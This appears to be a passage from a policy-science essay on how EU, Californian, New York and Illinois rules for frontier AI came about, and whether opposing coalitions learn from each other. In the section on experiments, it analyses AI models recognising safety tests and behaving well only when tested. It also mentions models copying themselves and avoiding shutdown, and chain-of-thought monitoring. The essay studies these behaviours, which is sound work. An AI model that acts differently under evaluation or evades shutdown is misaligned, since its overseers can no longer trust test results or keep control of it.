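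The final talks began on 6 December, and Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours. They had good reason to hurry because the Parliament would soon dissolve for the 2024 elections, as Bareis (2023) noted. If the talks had failed, both sides could have lost a law they had worked on for more than two years. Less than four weeks had passed since the walkout, too short a time for the slow learning the framework describes. The three governments more likely accepted a tolerable bargain than changed their minds.

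The final Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and secure the models against intruders. The negotiators set the computing threshold for these stricter rules at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Spanish figure, so the rules cover more models. But they dropped a Spanish proposal to make every developer evaluate its models. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The Act became law that summer, more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

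### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of model developers only in general terms. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls the drafting of the detailed code "the real fight". Thirteen experts chosen by the Commission started work on it in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants on successive drafts. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the original deadline.

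The strict-rules and light-rules coalitions both complained about the process. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports a claim by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that the companies had weakened the code through private workshops with the experts in charge. They said civil society groups mostly had to vote for questions with emojis in an online tool. The Commission denied favouring anyone. The American government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

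Nemitz and Oueslati argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some EU politicians had made company signatures the measure of success, which let companies bargain by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would refuse to sign, months before the experts finished the code. But companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and prove by other means that they do, which takes more work. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral also signed, but this does not show that it had come to like the rules, because the law was already in force and signing was probably the easiest way to comply.

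### California's second attempt

In California, the dispute began with SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm. Developers would also have had to be able to shut those models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The state Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

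In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that Newsom was criticising the bill for going both too far and not far enough.

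Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on future legislation. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had vocally opposed SB 1047, was one of its leaders (Fortune, 2024). The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave lawmakers principles summed up as "trust but verify". It emphasised transparency, incident reporting and thresholds that lawmakers could adjust as the technology changed (National Law Review, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, 2025).

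Newsom signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. It covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that lawmakers left out the "kill switch" and outside audits that earlier proposals had included.

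This sequence of veto, expert report and law looks like learning. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as building on the report. But Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, regardless of how people use them. The experts may have persuaded him that this was acceptable. A simpler explanation is that SB 53 demanded much less of the companies, and the report made it easier for him to sign a law resembling one he had vetoed.

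Bargaining also shaped SB 53. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a "tumultuous year of negotiations". The law requires companies to disclose their safety practices but does not assign outside auditors to verify them, so it only partly follows the principle of "trust but verify". Wiener accepted this after an earlier veto had shown him that his best alternative to a deal was probably another veto.

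### New York bargains over California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat like them, had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. New York's governors can also negotiate "chapter amendments" with the sponsors and legislative leaders, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The governor signs the bill on the understanding that the legislature will then change it.

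Hochul proposed replacing almost the whole bill with the text of SB 53. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she treated this as her best offer, the legislators could not accept it, and the two sides seemed to have reached a stalemate. She wrote in her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

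They agreed in December on SB 53's language with some stronger terms. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, even if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred. They must also describe their safety measures in detail, and a new state office will oversee the companies.

The sponsors gave up a ban on releasing unsafe models and lost a rule that would have used computing costs to decide which companies the law covered. The final law uses revenue instead, so it can exclude companies that have raised billions from investors but sell little, as well as Chinese developers with low revenue. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

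The result was closer to Hochul's offer than to the legislature's bill, as each side's alternatives to a deal would suggest. She could veto the bill and still support a version of SB 53 later, whereas the sponsors would have had to start again. The stalemate lasted months at most and did not hurt anyone the way the building ban at Lake Tahoe had hurt the lot owners. The signing deadline forced a decision, much as the coming elections had in Brussels.

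Gounardes claimed to have fought off an attempt by tech and venture capital to write their own safety law. Bores said the negotiators had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Neither they nor Hochul said they had changed their minds. The negotiation was between politicians of one party, with the AI companies lobbying from outside, so it was not quite a settlement between rival coalitions.

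### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois lawmakers modelled SB 315 largely on the California and New York laws, but added the annual audit that California had left out. From 2028, covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to check their compliance each year. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to AnIntent, a website that cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. He explained that Congress and the president should have passed something similar but had been unwilling to, WTTW reported in *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

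OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to the news aggregator Particle News in *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Trade groups criticised it, warning about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Its move towards stricter rules is the clearest change of position by a company in any of the four cases.

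OpenAI's managers may have concluded from experience that such laws were workable. But SB 315 is milder than SB 1047, and the company already had to prepare most of the same documents for California. It also had reason to prefer similar laws across states, as chemical companies did when the number of state rules grew before 2016. Each of these reasons would explain OpenAI's public support, so that support does not prove that anyone's policy core beliefs had changed.

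### What produced the rules

| Rules | Time from main dispute to result | Main route | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act's rules on general-purpose models | November 2021 to December 2023 | Learning put them on the agenda, negotiation settled them | Policy core |
| EU Code of Practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | Negotiation | Secondary |
| California SB 53 | September 2024 to September 2025 | Learning and negotiation | Mostly secondary |
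| New York RAISE Act, as amended | June 2025 to early 2026 | Negotiation | Mostly secondary |
| Illinois SB 315 | May to July 2026 | Learning from other states | Mostly secondary |

The learning in these cases happened mainly among people who already had the power to decide. Council officials learned from campaigners that a draft had a gap, a governor commissioned a report, and Illinois legislators studied other states' laws. This fits the framework, in which information can change policy through brokers and officials even when opposing coalitions remain unconvinced. It is much weaker evidence that the strict-rules and light-rules coalitions learned from each other.

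No higher jurisdiction imposed the state laws, and the federal government opposed state regulation through Trump's order. For France and Germany, the AI Act comes from a higher jurisdiction, since EU law overrides national law, but both governments helped write it.

None of the cases depended on an internal event either, although AI systems had already caused embarrassment and some harm. Gstrein and colleagues mention lawyers in the United States and South Africa who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Such failures gave supporters of regulation useful examples, but were far smaller than an oil spill or the collapse of a fishery, and nobody had to suspend the existing policy because of them.

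### Was ChatGPT the shock?

All four laws came after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January 2023 it had about 100 million monthly users, according to an estimate that Gstrein and colleagues cite. Its popularity made AI a general public concern. The framework counts changes in public opinion as external events, so a strict reader could say that none of these laws is an example of change without a shock.

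The launch is harder to classify. In the United States, it came from inside the subsystem, because the company regularly takes part in AI policy, but it was not a crisis, failure or scandal, as internal events usually are. For the EU, it was external in the sense that it happened abroad, as Three Mile Island was for Sweden.

The EU Council adopted its position on general-purpose AI only six days after the launch, too soon for 27 governments to have drafted the provisions after it. Uuk's account of warnings and proposals in 2021 fits this timing. He has an interest in stressing his own organisation's foresight, but the Council's press release supports him on this point.

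ChatGPT probably affected how far the rules went. The Council's version in December 2022 left the Commission to set the duties later, while the Parliament's version six months later put them in the law and applied them to the models themselves. Gstrein and colleagues call the Parliament's text the first to take full account of the new systems, and even Uuk writes that ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore".

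However, *How the European Parliament discussed AI*, from the German research institute CAIS, summarises a study by Goldmann and Plümer which found that the Parliament's basic narratives about AI stayed largely the same despite ChatGPT. Both findings can be true if ChatGPT made an existing argument urgent without changing it. The boom also strengthened the other side, because by November 2023 the French government had a national champion to protect in Mistral, founded that year.

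The release of ChatGPT explains less about AI rules in the American states. It came almost two years before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and almost three before he signed SB 53. It may explain why legislators were writing AI bills at all, but because it preceded both decisions, it cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

The presidential election of November 2024, an external event, fell between the two decisions. It may have given Democratic governors more reason to act, because they could no longer expect much from Washington. Hochul and Pritzker both complained about federal inaction when they signed. But Wiener had already complained of "Congress's continuing paralysis" when he responded to the veto, five weeks before the election, so the argument for state laws did not depend on it.

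The framework counts policy decisions in other subsystems as external events, so even SB 53 could be an external event for New York and Illinois. A legislature that copied another state's law would then have acted after a shock. Such a broad interpretation would save the old hypothesis, but only by making it almost impossible to refute.

None of these possible shocks was a warning shot. ChatGPT was a commercial success that showed many people what AI could do and visibly harmed few of them. The European case suggests that an impressive product can help strengthen rules that officials are already drafting. Anyone who expects AI rules to follow an accident has to explain why these were adopted without one.

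### Is every first law a major change?

At the other extreme, one could count every first law on AI as a major policy change, because there was nothing before it. Wiener gave this view some support after the veto, when he said that companies building extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. How far the government should act is a policy core question, and a government changes its position on that question when it turns voluntary promises into legal duties.

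But leaving safety to the companies was also a policy, and it had defenders. *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US* applies the advocacy coalition framework to the Biden years and identifies two coalitions, one favoring minimal regulation and the other stricter controls. These are similar to the light-rules and strict-rules coalitions described here. The light-rules coalition wanted no binding rules, so a new law should count as major only if it departs substantially from that position.

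Counting each state's first law as a major change would also produce odd results. The New York and Illinois laws would both count, even though they resembled California's. If California later gave its officials the power to stop dangerous models, that would be recorded only as an amendment. The total would depend on how many states passed similar laws.

A better test is who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and what the government can do if it disagrees. In the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model, demand changes, have it removed from the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, so nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will use them. But on paper, the Act changes the policy core by moving the final decision about the most capable models from the company to a public authority.

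In the three states, the company still decides what goes into its safety plan, but it must publish the plan, follow it and report incidents. New York's original bill would have changed the policy core by forbidding the release of unsafe models, but Hochul got the legislators to drop this and other provisions.

The Illinois audit checks whether a company complies with the law and follows its plan, but the company still decides what the plan requires. Illinois's penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million.

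The state AI laws resemble Colorado's rule on disclosing fracturing chemicals, which was a minor change, because people who disagree about whether government should be able to stop a model can still agree that companies should publish their plans. The comparison is imperfect, since Colorado already regulated drilling, while these states had no law aimed at the most capable AI systems. Classifying the AI laws as mostly secondary changes is therefore a judgement, and a researcher who gave more weight to the step from voluntary to compulsory disclosure could reasonably disagree.

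The state laws may also have a larger effect together than any one of them has alone. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), calls the laws "essentially a national framework". New York adopted a shorter reporting deadline than California's within three months, and Illinois restored the audit within ten. If other states continue in the same way, a series of secondary changes could eventually remove the decision about safety from the companies. But legislators could equally decide that disclosure is sufficient.

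Because AI policy is new, these cases can prove only so much about the framework, which was designed for mature subsystems where a dominant coalition has a programme to defend. No American state had an office, a budget or a group of beneficiaries attached to the old policy of leaving AI companies alone. Major change should be easier in a new field, which makes it more notable that the American laws changed so little.

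Among the four cases, the EU's rules on models are the clearest major change and the one ChatGPT influenced most. The framework's older hypothesis would predict this pattern, though four cases are too few to confirm it. The rest of the AI Act fits that hypothesis less well. *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform* (2022) traces the EU's integrated AI policy back to 2017, and the Commission proposed binding duties for high-risk uses 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably still have passed a major AI law, but with weaker duties for the developers of the most capable models.

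## Does AI policy meet the conditions for learning between opponents?

Officials and legislators learned enough about AI between 2021 and 2026 to help write new rules, but there is little sign that the strict-rules and light-rules coalitions learned from each other. Sabatier and his colleagues developed their conditions for such learning with disputes like water policy in mind, so applying them to AI takes judgement. The ratings below, for October 2026, are inferences from the theory, and another analyst could reasonably rate several conditions differently.

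| Condition | Does AI policy meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have technical staff | Mostly | Both have experts, but developers control access to unreleased models |
| The conflict threatens at most one side's policy core | Only on narrow questions | Reporting deadlines are secondary, but power over releases is not |
| Both sides accept the data | Partly | They share some capability tests, which the strongest models are outgrowing |
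| Both sides accept the theory | No | They disagree about whether long theoretical arguments count as evidence |
| Researchers can run controlled experiments | Partly | They can repeat tests cheaply, but some models recognise them |
| Rivals feel they must attend a prestigious forum | No | Opponents of regulation can stay away at little cost |
| Undecided people have influence | Yes, for now | Many politicians have not settled on a side |

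### An informed conflict

Both coalitions can follow a technical argument. The strict-rules coalition can draw on university scientists and non-profit groups that run their own tests on AI systems, and the light-rules coalition on engineers at the companies that oppose regulation. The companies between the two camps employ many of the people who build the most capable models. Access to unreleased models is less equal, because outsiders can usually study them only if the developer agrees. A dispute about such a model may therefore have well-informed people on only one side.

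The intensity of the conflict depends on the question. The deadline for reporting an incident threatens nobody's policy core beliefs, and evidence about how long investigations take might change some minds. Whether a public authority may block the release of an AI system involves the policy core beliefs of both coalitions. In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate, since an opponent of regulation may resist a modest audit for fear that it could lead to a licensing requirement.

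Early American state laws hid this difficulty. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examines four laws from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Members of both parties could agree on light measures, such as telling job applicants that software would assess them. But some Republicans may have accepted such a rule because it cost little or implicitly approved the use of AI, while some Democrats may have seen it as a first step towards stronger rules. Jacobson and her co-authors call this "pseudo-consensus". Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, so the survey is a rough guide.

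The fight has since become more bitter, though it is not simply between the parties. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside Conservative Coalitions Battling AI Policy* (2026), several conservative coalitions were competing for influence over AI policy in January, and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon called the struggle over regulation one of the most intense facing the Trump administration. When a dispute divides a party, some opponents already know and trust each other, which should help them listen. That trust helps less if one side is winning, because a coalition that is getting what it wants has little reason to study its opponents' evidence. *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US* concludes that the coalition favouring minimal regulation effectively steered federal policy under President Biden.

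### Capability scores and risk estimates

The most useful shared measure is probably the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how people with different expectations can use this measure. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public when a model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

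Experts, superforecasters and the public also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. Their median forecasts were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was most of the growth that experts and superforecasters expected for the year, and slightly more than the public expected. Few policy disputes give both sides such quick feedback on a forecast they can check.

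However, the measure is least reliable for the models that people argue about most. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The early version of Mythos had reached at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If the model completes nearly all the long tasks, too few failures remain to show where the curve falls to 50%, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. To measure these models reliably, METR would need longer tasks, which take more time to write and to test on people.

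Agreement about what a model can do would not settle how dangerous it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) notes that risk forecasts "vary wildly". It contrasts a 25% forecast it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with the 2% by 2050 that the institute's expert panel forecast. The two figures do not describe quite the same outcome or period, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve.

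Some sceptics reject such numbers as a basis for policy. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted 2026) argues that no validated model or method supports them. Its co-author Arvind Narayanan nevertheless advises the institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable. He accepts forecasts that people can check within a few years but objects to estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. This leaves a good deal of common ground, though not on the estimates that people worried about AI care about most.

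Stating uncertainty as a range instead of a single number might help. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with hidden faces. Suppose you know that one face has a star and two are blank, but you cannot see the other three. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. An optimist and a pessimist would disagree if each had to give a single number, but both could accept the range and would know that seeing the hidden faces would narrow it. A range would not settle the dispute about AI, because the two sides also disagree about what is already known.

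Past forecasts do not show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the answers 169 people gave in 2022 to 38 short-term questions, and found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress on three well-known AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

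AI models may become another source of forecasts. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which several of them estimate the chance of catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that an earlier test by the institute found them significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Legislators need answers to such questions when they consider a proposed rule. The models also come from companies with a stake in the answers, so a coalition that distrusts those companies would have reason to dismiss the forecasts.

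### Experiments on a subject that may notice

Sabatier and his colleagues expected more learning about natural systems than about social ones, partly because controlled experiments are easier to run on natural systems. They are even easier to run on an AI model, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change a single sentence of its instructions.

But some models can tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This does not prove that the model would behave differently in a test, but it gives sceptics a reasonable objection to reassuring test results. Stronger models have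 appeared since.

If a dangerous model can recognise a safety test, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety, but a failure can still be strong evidence of danger. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. The safe model is then nearly five times as likely to pass. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises the test half of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 60% of the time, so the safe model is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass. The dangerous model is still eight times as likely to fail, at 40% against 5%. If it recognised the test nine times in ten, a pass would be almost no evidence of safety.

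Experiments can therefore raise alarm more easily than they can reduce it. This makes it harder for the strict-rules coalition to learn from the light-rules one. Tests of models also can't settle the part of the dispute about how companies and governments will react to danger.

### Who comes to the forums

| Forum | Who must take part | Who pays | Do sceptics take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody, though governments nominate advisers | Mainly the British government | Some academic ones |
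| AI safety institutes | Mostly nobody, since companies offer their models | The host government | Rarely, because the institutes test models and do not host debates |
| Joint papers by company and academic scientists | Nobody, since the authors choose each other | The authors' employers | Seldom |
| American state AI committees | Members appointed by the state | The state | It varies |

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to the professional forum that Sabatier had in mind. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contribute, and some 30 countries and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel. The report describes the evidence and the disagreements without recommending policies, which makes it easier for people with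 different politics to work on it. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the first full edition, so it had input from at least one prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk.

The report's weak points are its chair and its participants. Yoshua Bengio, who leads it, is one of the most respected scientists in the field, but he has also campaigned for strong precautions and in 2023 signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Advocates of light regulation would struggle to see him as neutral. The investors and trade associations that fight AI bills in American legislatures do not have to answer the report in front of their peers, because they can lobby just as well without reading it.

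The AI safety institutes are government offices that test advanced models. They have technical staff, and in Britain and the United States companies have mostly given them access voluntarily, but they depend on whoever governs. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Jacobson and colleagues connect the new name to Vice President J. D. Vance's statement in Paris in 2025 that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity". The renaming suggests that an institute can change coalitions after an election, which makes its findings easier for the losing side to ignore.

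Joint papers spread the cost across rival employers, as Sabatier and Weible advise. For *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), for example, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues brought together scientists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, universities and the British institute. They argued that when models reason in words, overseers have a chance to notice bad intentions, and that developers could easily lose this chance. Although they work for competitors, nearly all of them already took the danger seriously, so the paper is better classed as learning between firms, or within one coalition, than as learning between opponents.

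In the United States, many states have set up committees to study AI and recommend policy. Like the Californian working group, these committees are closer to lawmakers. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of their reports, finds that they acknowledge both benefits and risks but systematically emphasise the benefits. That emphasis may reflect the evidence, or who sat on the committees and what governors asked them to do. Either way, members of the strict-rules coalition are unlikely to accept such a report as the work of a neutral forum.

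### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The most careful attempt to make opponents on AI risk learn from each other took place in April and May 2023. It followed a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists discussed threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither side materially changed the other's views despite payments for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the smaller 2023 experiment to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment.

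The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

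| Group | Members | Median hours spent | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Nine superforecasters, two AI experts | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | Eleven AI experts | 31 | 25% | 20% |

The worried group moved five percentage points, but argument was not the only cause. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. This had persuaded them that society might cope better than they had feared. The framework classifies such a swing in public opinion as an external event.

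Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case was not the main obstacle either. Many of their differences were about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

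One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Such a discovery would worry the sceptics, and years without one would reassure the others. If models can recognise tests, though, the absence of a discovery would be less reassuring than it seemed in 2023. Even so, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Economic effects and progress on many ordinary abilities, which feature in most public arguments about AI, were weak cruxes.

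The gap was also too large for a few good studies to close. Expressed as odds, the worried group's final estimate was about 200 times the sceptics'. Three independent findings, each five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would have taken the sceptics from 0.12% to about 13% and the worried group from 20% to about 97%. The groups would have been further apart in percentage points than when they began.

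Comparison with other fields suggests the result was poor but not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had designed studies jointly with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. These answers are self-reported, however, and the scholars had new data from their joint studies, which the AI forecasters did not.

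The experiment had several weaknesses as a test of the professional forum. It was small and lasted two months, while Sabatier and Weible recommend about a year. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for work on AI risk, funded it, and the foundation's staff helped recruit the worried group. Nobody in it represented a company or a legislature. That last weakness should have made learning easier, because the participants had no employer's position to defend, so the small movement is still evidence against the idea that a well-run discussion will bring opponents together.

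The two groups in the experiment might support the same rule despite their different estimates, as in the salmon example. Both put the chance that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%, and several sceptics found their own low estimates of the risk alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of most people dying and a 25% chance. But these sceptics were forecasters interested in AI risk, and a trade association that opposes a bill may weigh a 1% chance quite differently.

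### Forecasts since 2025

The institute's current panel tracks the same people's opinions over three years. In the summer of 2025 the institute asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and farming at 9. It asked again in April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

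Both groups watched the same models improve, and the group with lower expectations moved further, though nobody had organised a debate between them. This resembles the slow enlightenment Carol Weiss described more than learning in a forum. Most people changed little, and 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. The public barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, and ended up further from the experts than before.

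The scale measures importance, and someone can think AI is as important as farming without fearing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey based on answers from May and June, covers harm more directly. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly.

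Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore a disagreement about speed, and events over the next few years will settle some of that even if neither side persuades the other. Most of the disagreement about danger will remain, because a fivefold increase would raise the median sceptic's 2023 estimate from 0.12% to 0.6%, still far below the worried group's.

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller harms. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict a model's release on safety grounds by 2030.

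The panels do not show that the sceptics and the worried have converged since 2023, because the people and the definitions are different. The current experts include economists, company leaders and policy researchers chosen for their knowledge, while the worried group of 2023 was chosen for its worry. Only the question about AI's importance was put to the same people more than once.

The Forecasting Research Institute has at least responded to a mistake as a professional forum should. Readers of its *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel, objected to how it described a question about what the panel would later think. The institute revised both the report and the post, and the critics thanked it publicly.

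### A young subsystem

People in a young policy field may not yet know which side they are on, which might make them easier to persuade. AI policy is young by the framework's standards. Few of the organisations involved had units working on it ten years ago, and the government institutes that test advanced models date from 2023 or later. The conference paper *The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025) also treats Chinese AI policy as a new subsystem in which coalitions are still forming.

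In *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Garic and Leifeld (2025) studied how new policy fields mature. They coded public statements about Covid in three British newspapers in March 2020 and again in October and November. At first, most organisations joined a broad search for solutions across party lines, while a few interest groups defended their own industries. The organisations in the search then split over which solutions worked. Finally, the resulting groups merged with each other and with the interest groups into two coalitions, each with fairly uniform views. Garic and Leifeld cite an estimate that a new subsystem can need up to ten years to mature, but the British one did so within about eight months, during an emergency.

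In terms of Garic and Leifeld's model, AI policy in the American states seems to have left the first stage but not quite finished the third. The broad agreement that Jacobson and colleagues found up to 2022 looks like the common search of the first stage. Since then, they report, AI has become attached to subjects that the parties already fight over, companies have coordinated their lobbying, and proposals have moved from disclosure to stronger measures. Conservatives are divided and some companies fall between the coalitions, which suggests that the sorting into coalitions is incomplete. This comparison is rough because it relies on one model, which was based on a pandemic.

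Some people did change their minds in the early period. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Some legislators opposed regulating it. Then a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms to make decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A computer science professor also testified. Some of the opponents became interested, and the bill won unanimous support. Its sponsor, a Republican, had presented it as a question about government and technology, which kept it out of the usual dispute over crime.

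Jacobson and colleagues call this manoeuvre subsystem shopping, the search for an existing policy field in which an issue will meet the least resistance. It works while nobody controls the issue. In Idaho, the bail industry also helped because it stood to lose business to the software, so new information was not the only reason for the result.

A new subsystem also has drawbacks for learning, including few long data series and no settled theory. Joint forums, which should help opponents learn, may also help undecided people find allies. Garic and Leifeld cite research by Wiedemann and Ingold that links participation in shared forums with the shift from vague preferences to coalitions with stable beliefs.

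AI policy was very new in 2023, yet the 22 participants in that year's experiment already held views too firm for eight weeks of discussion to shift much. The newness of the issue seems to help very little with people who have spent years thinking about AI's dangers, but it does seem to help with legislators who have not thought much about AI. A working group that wants to change policy through learning would probably do better to give its evidence to those legislators, before party leaders tell them what to think.

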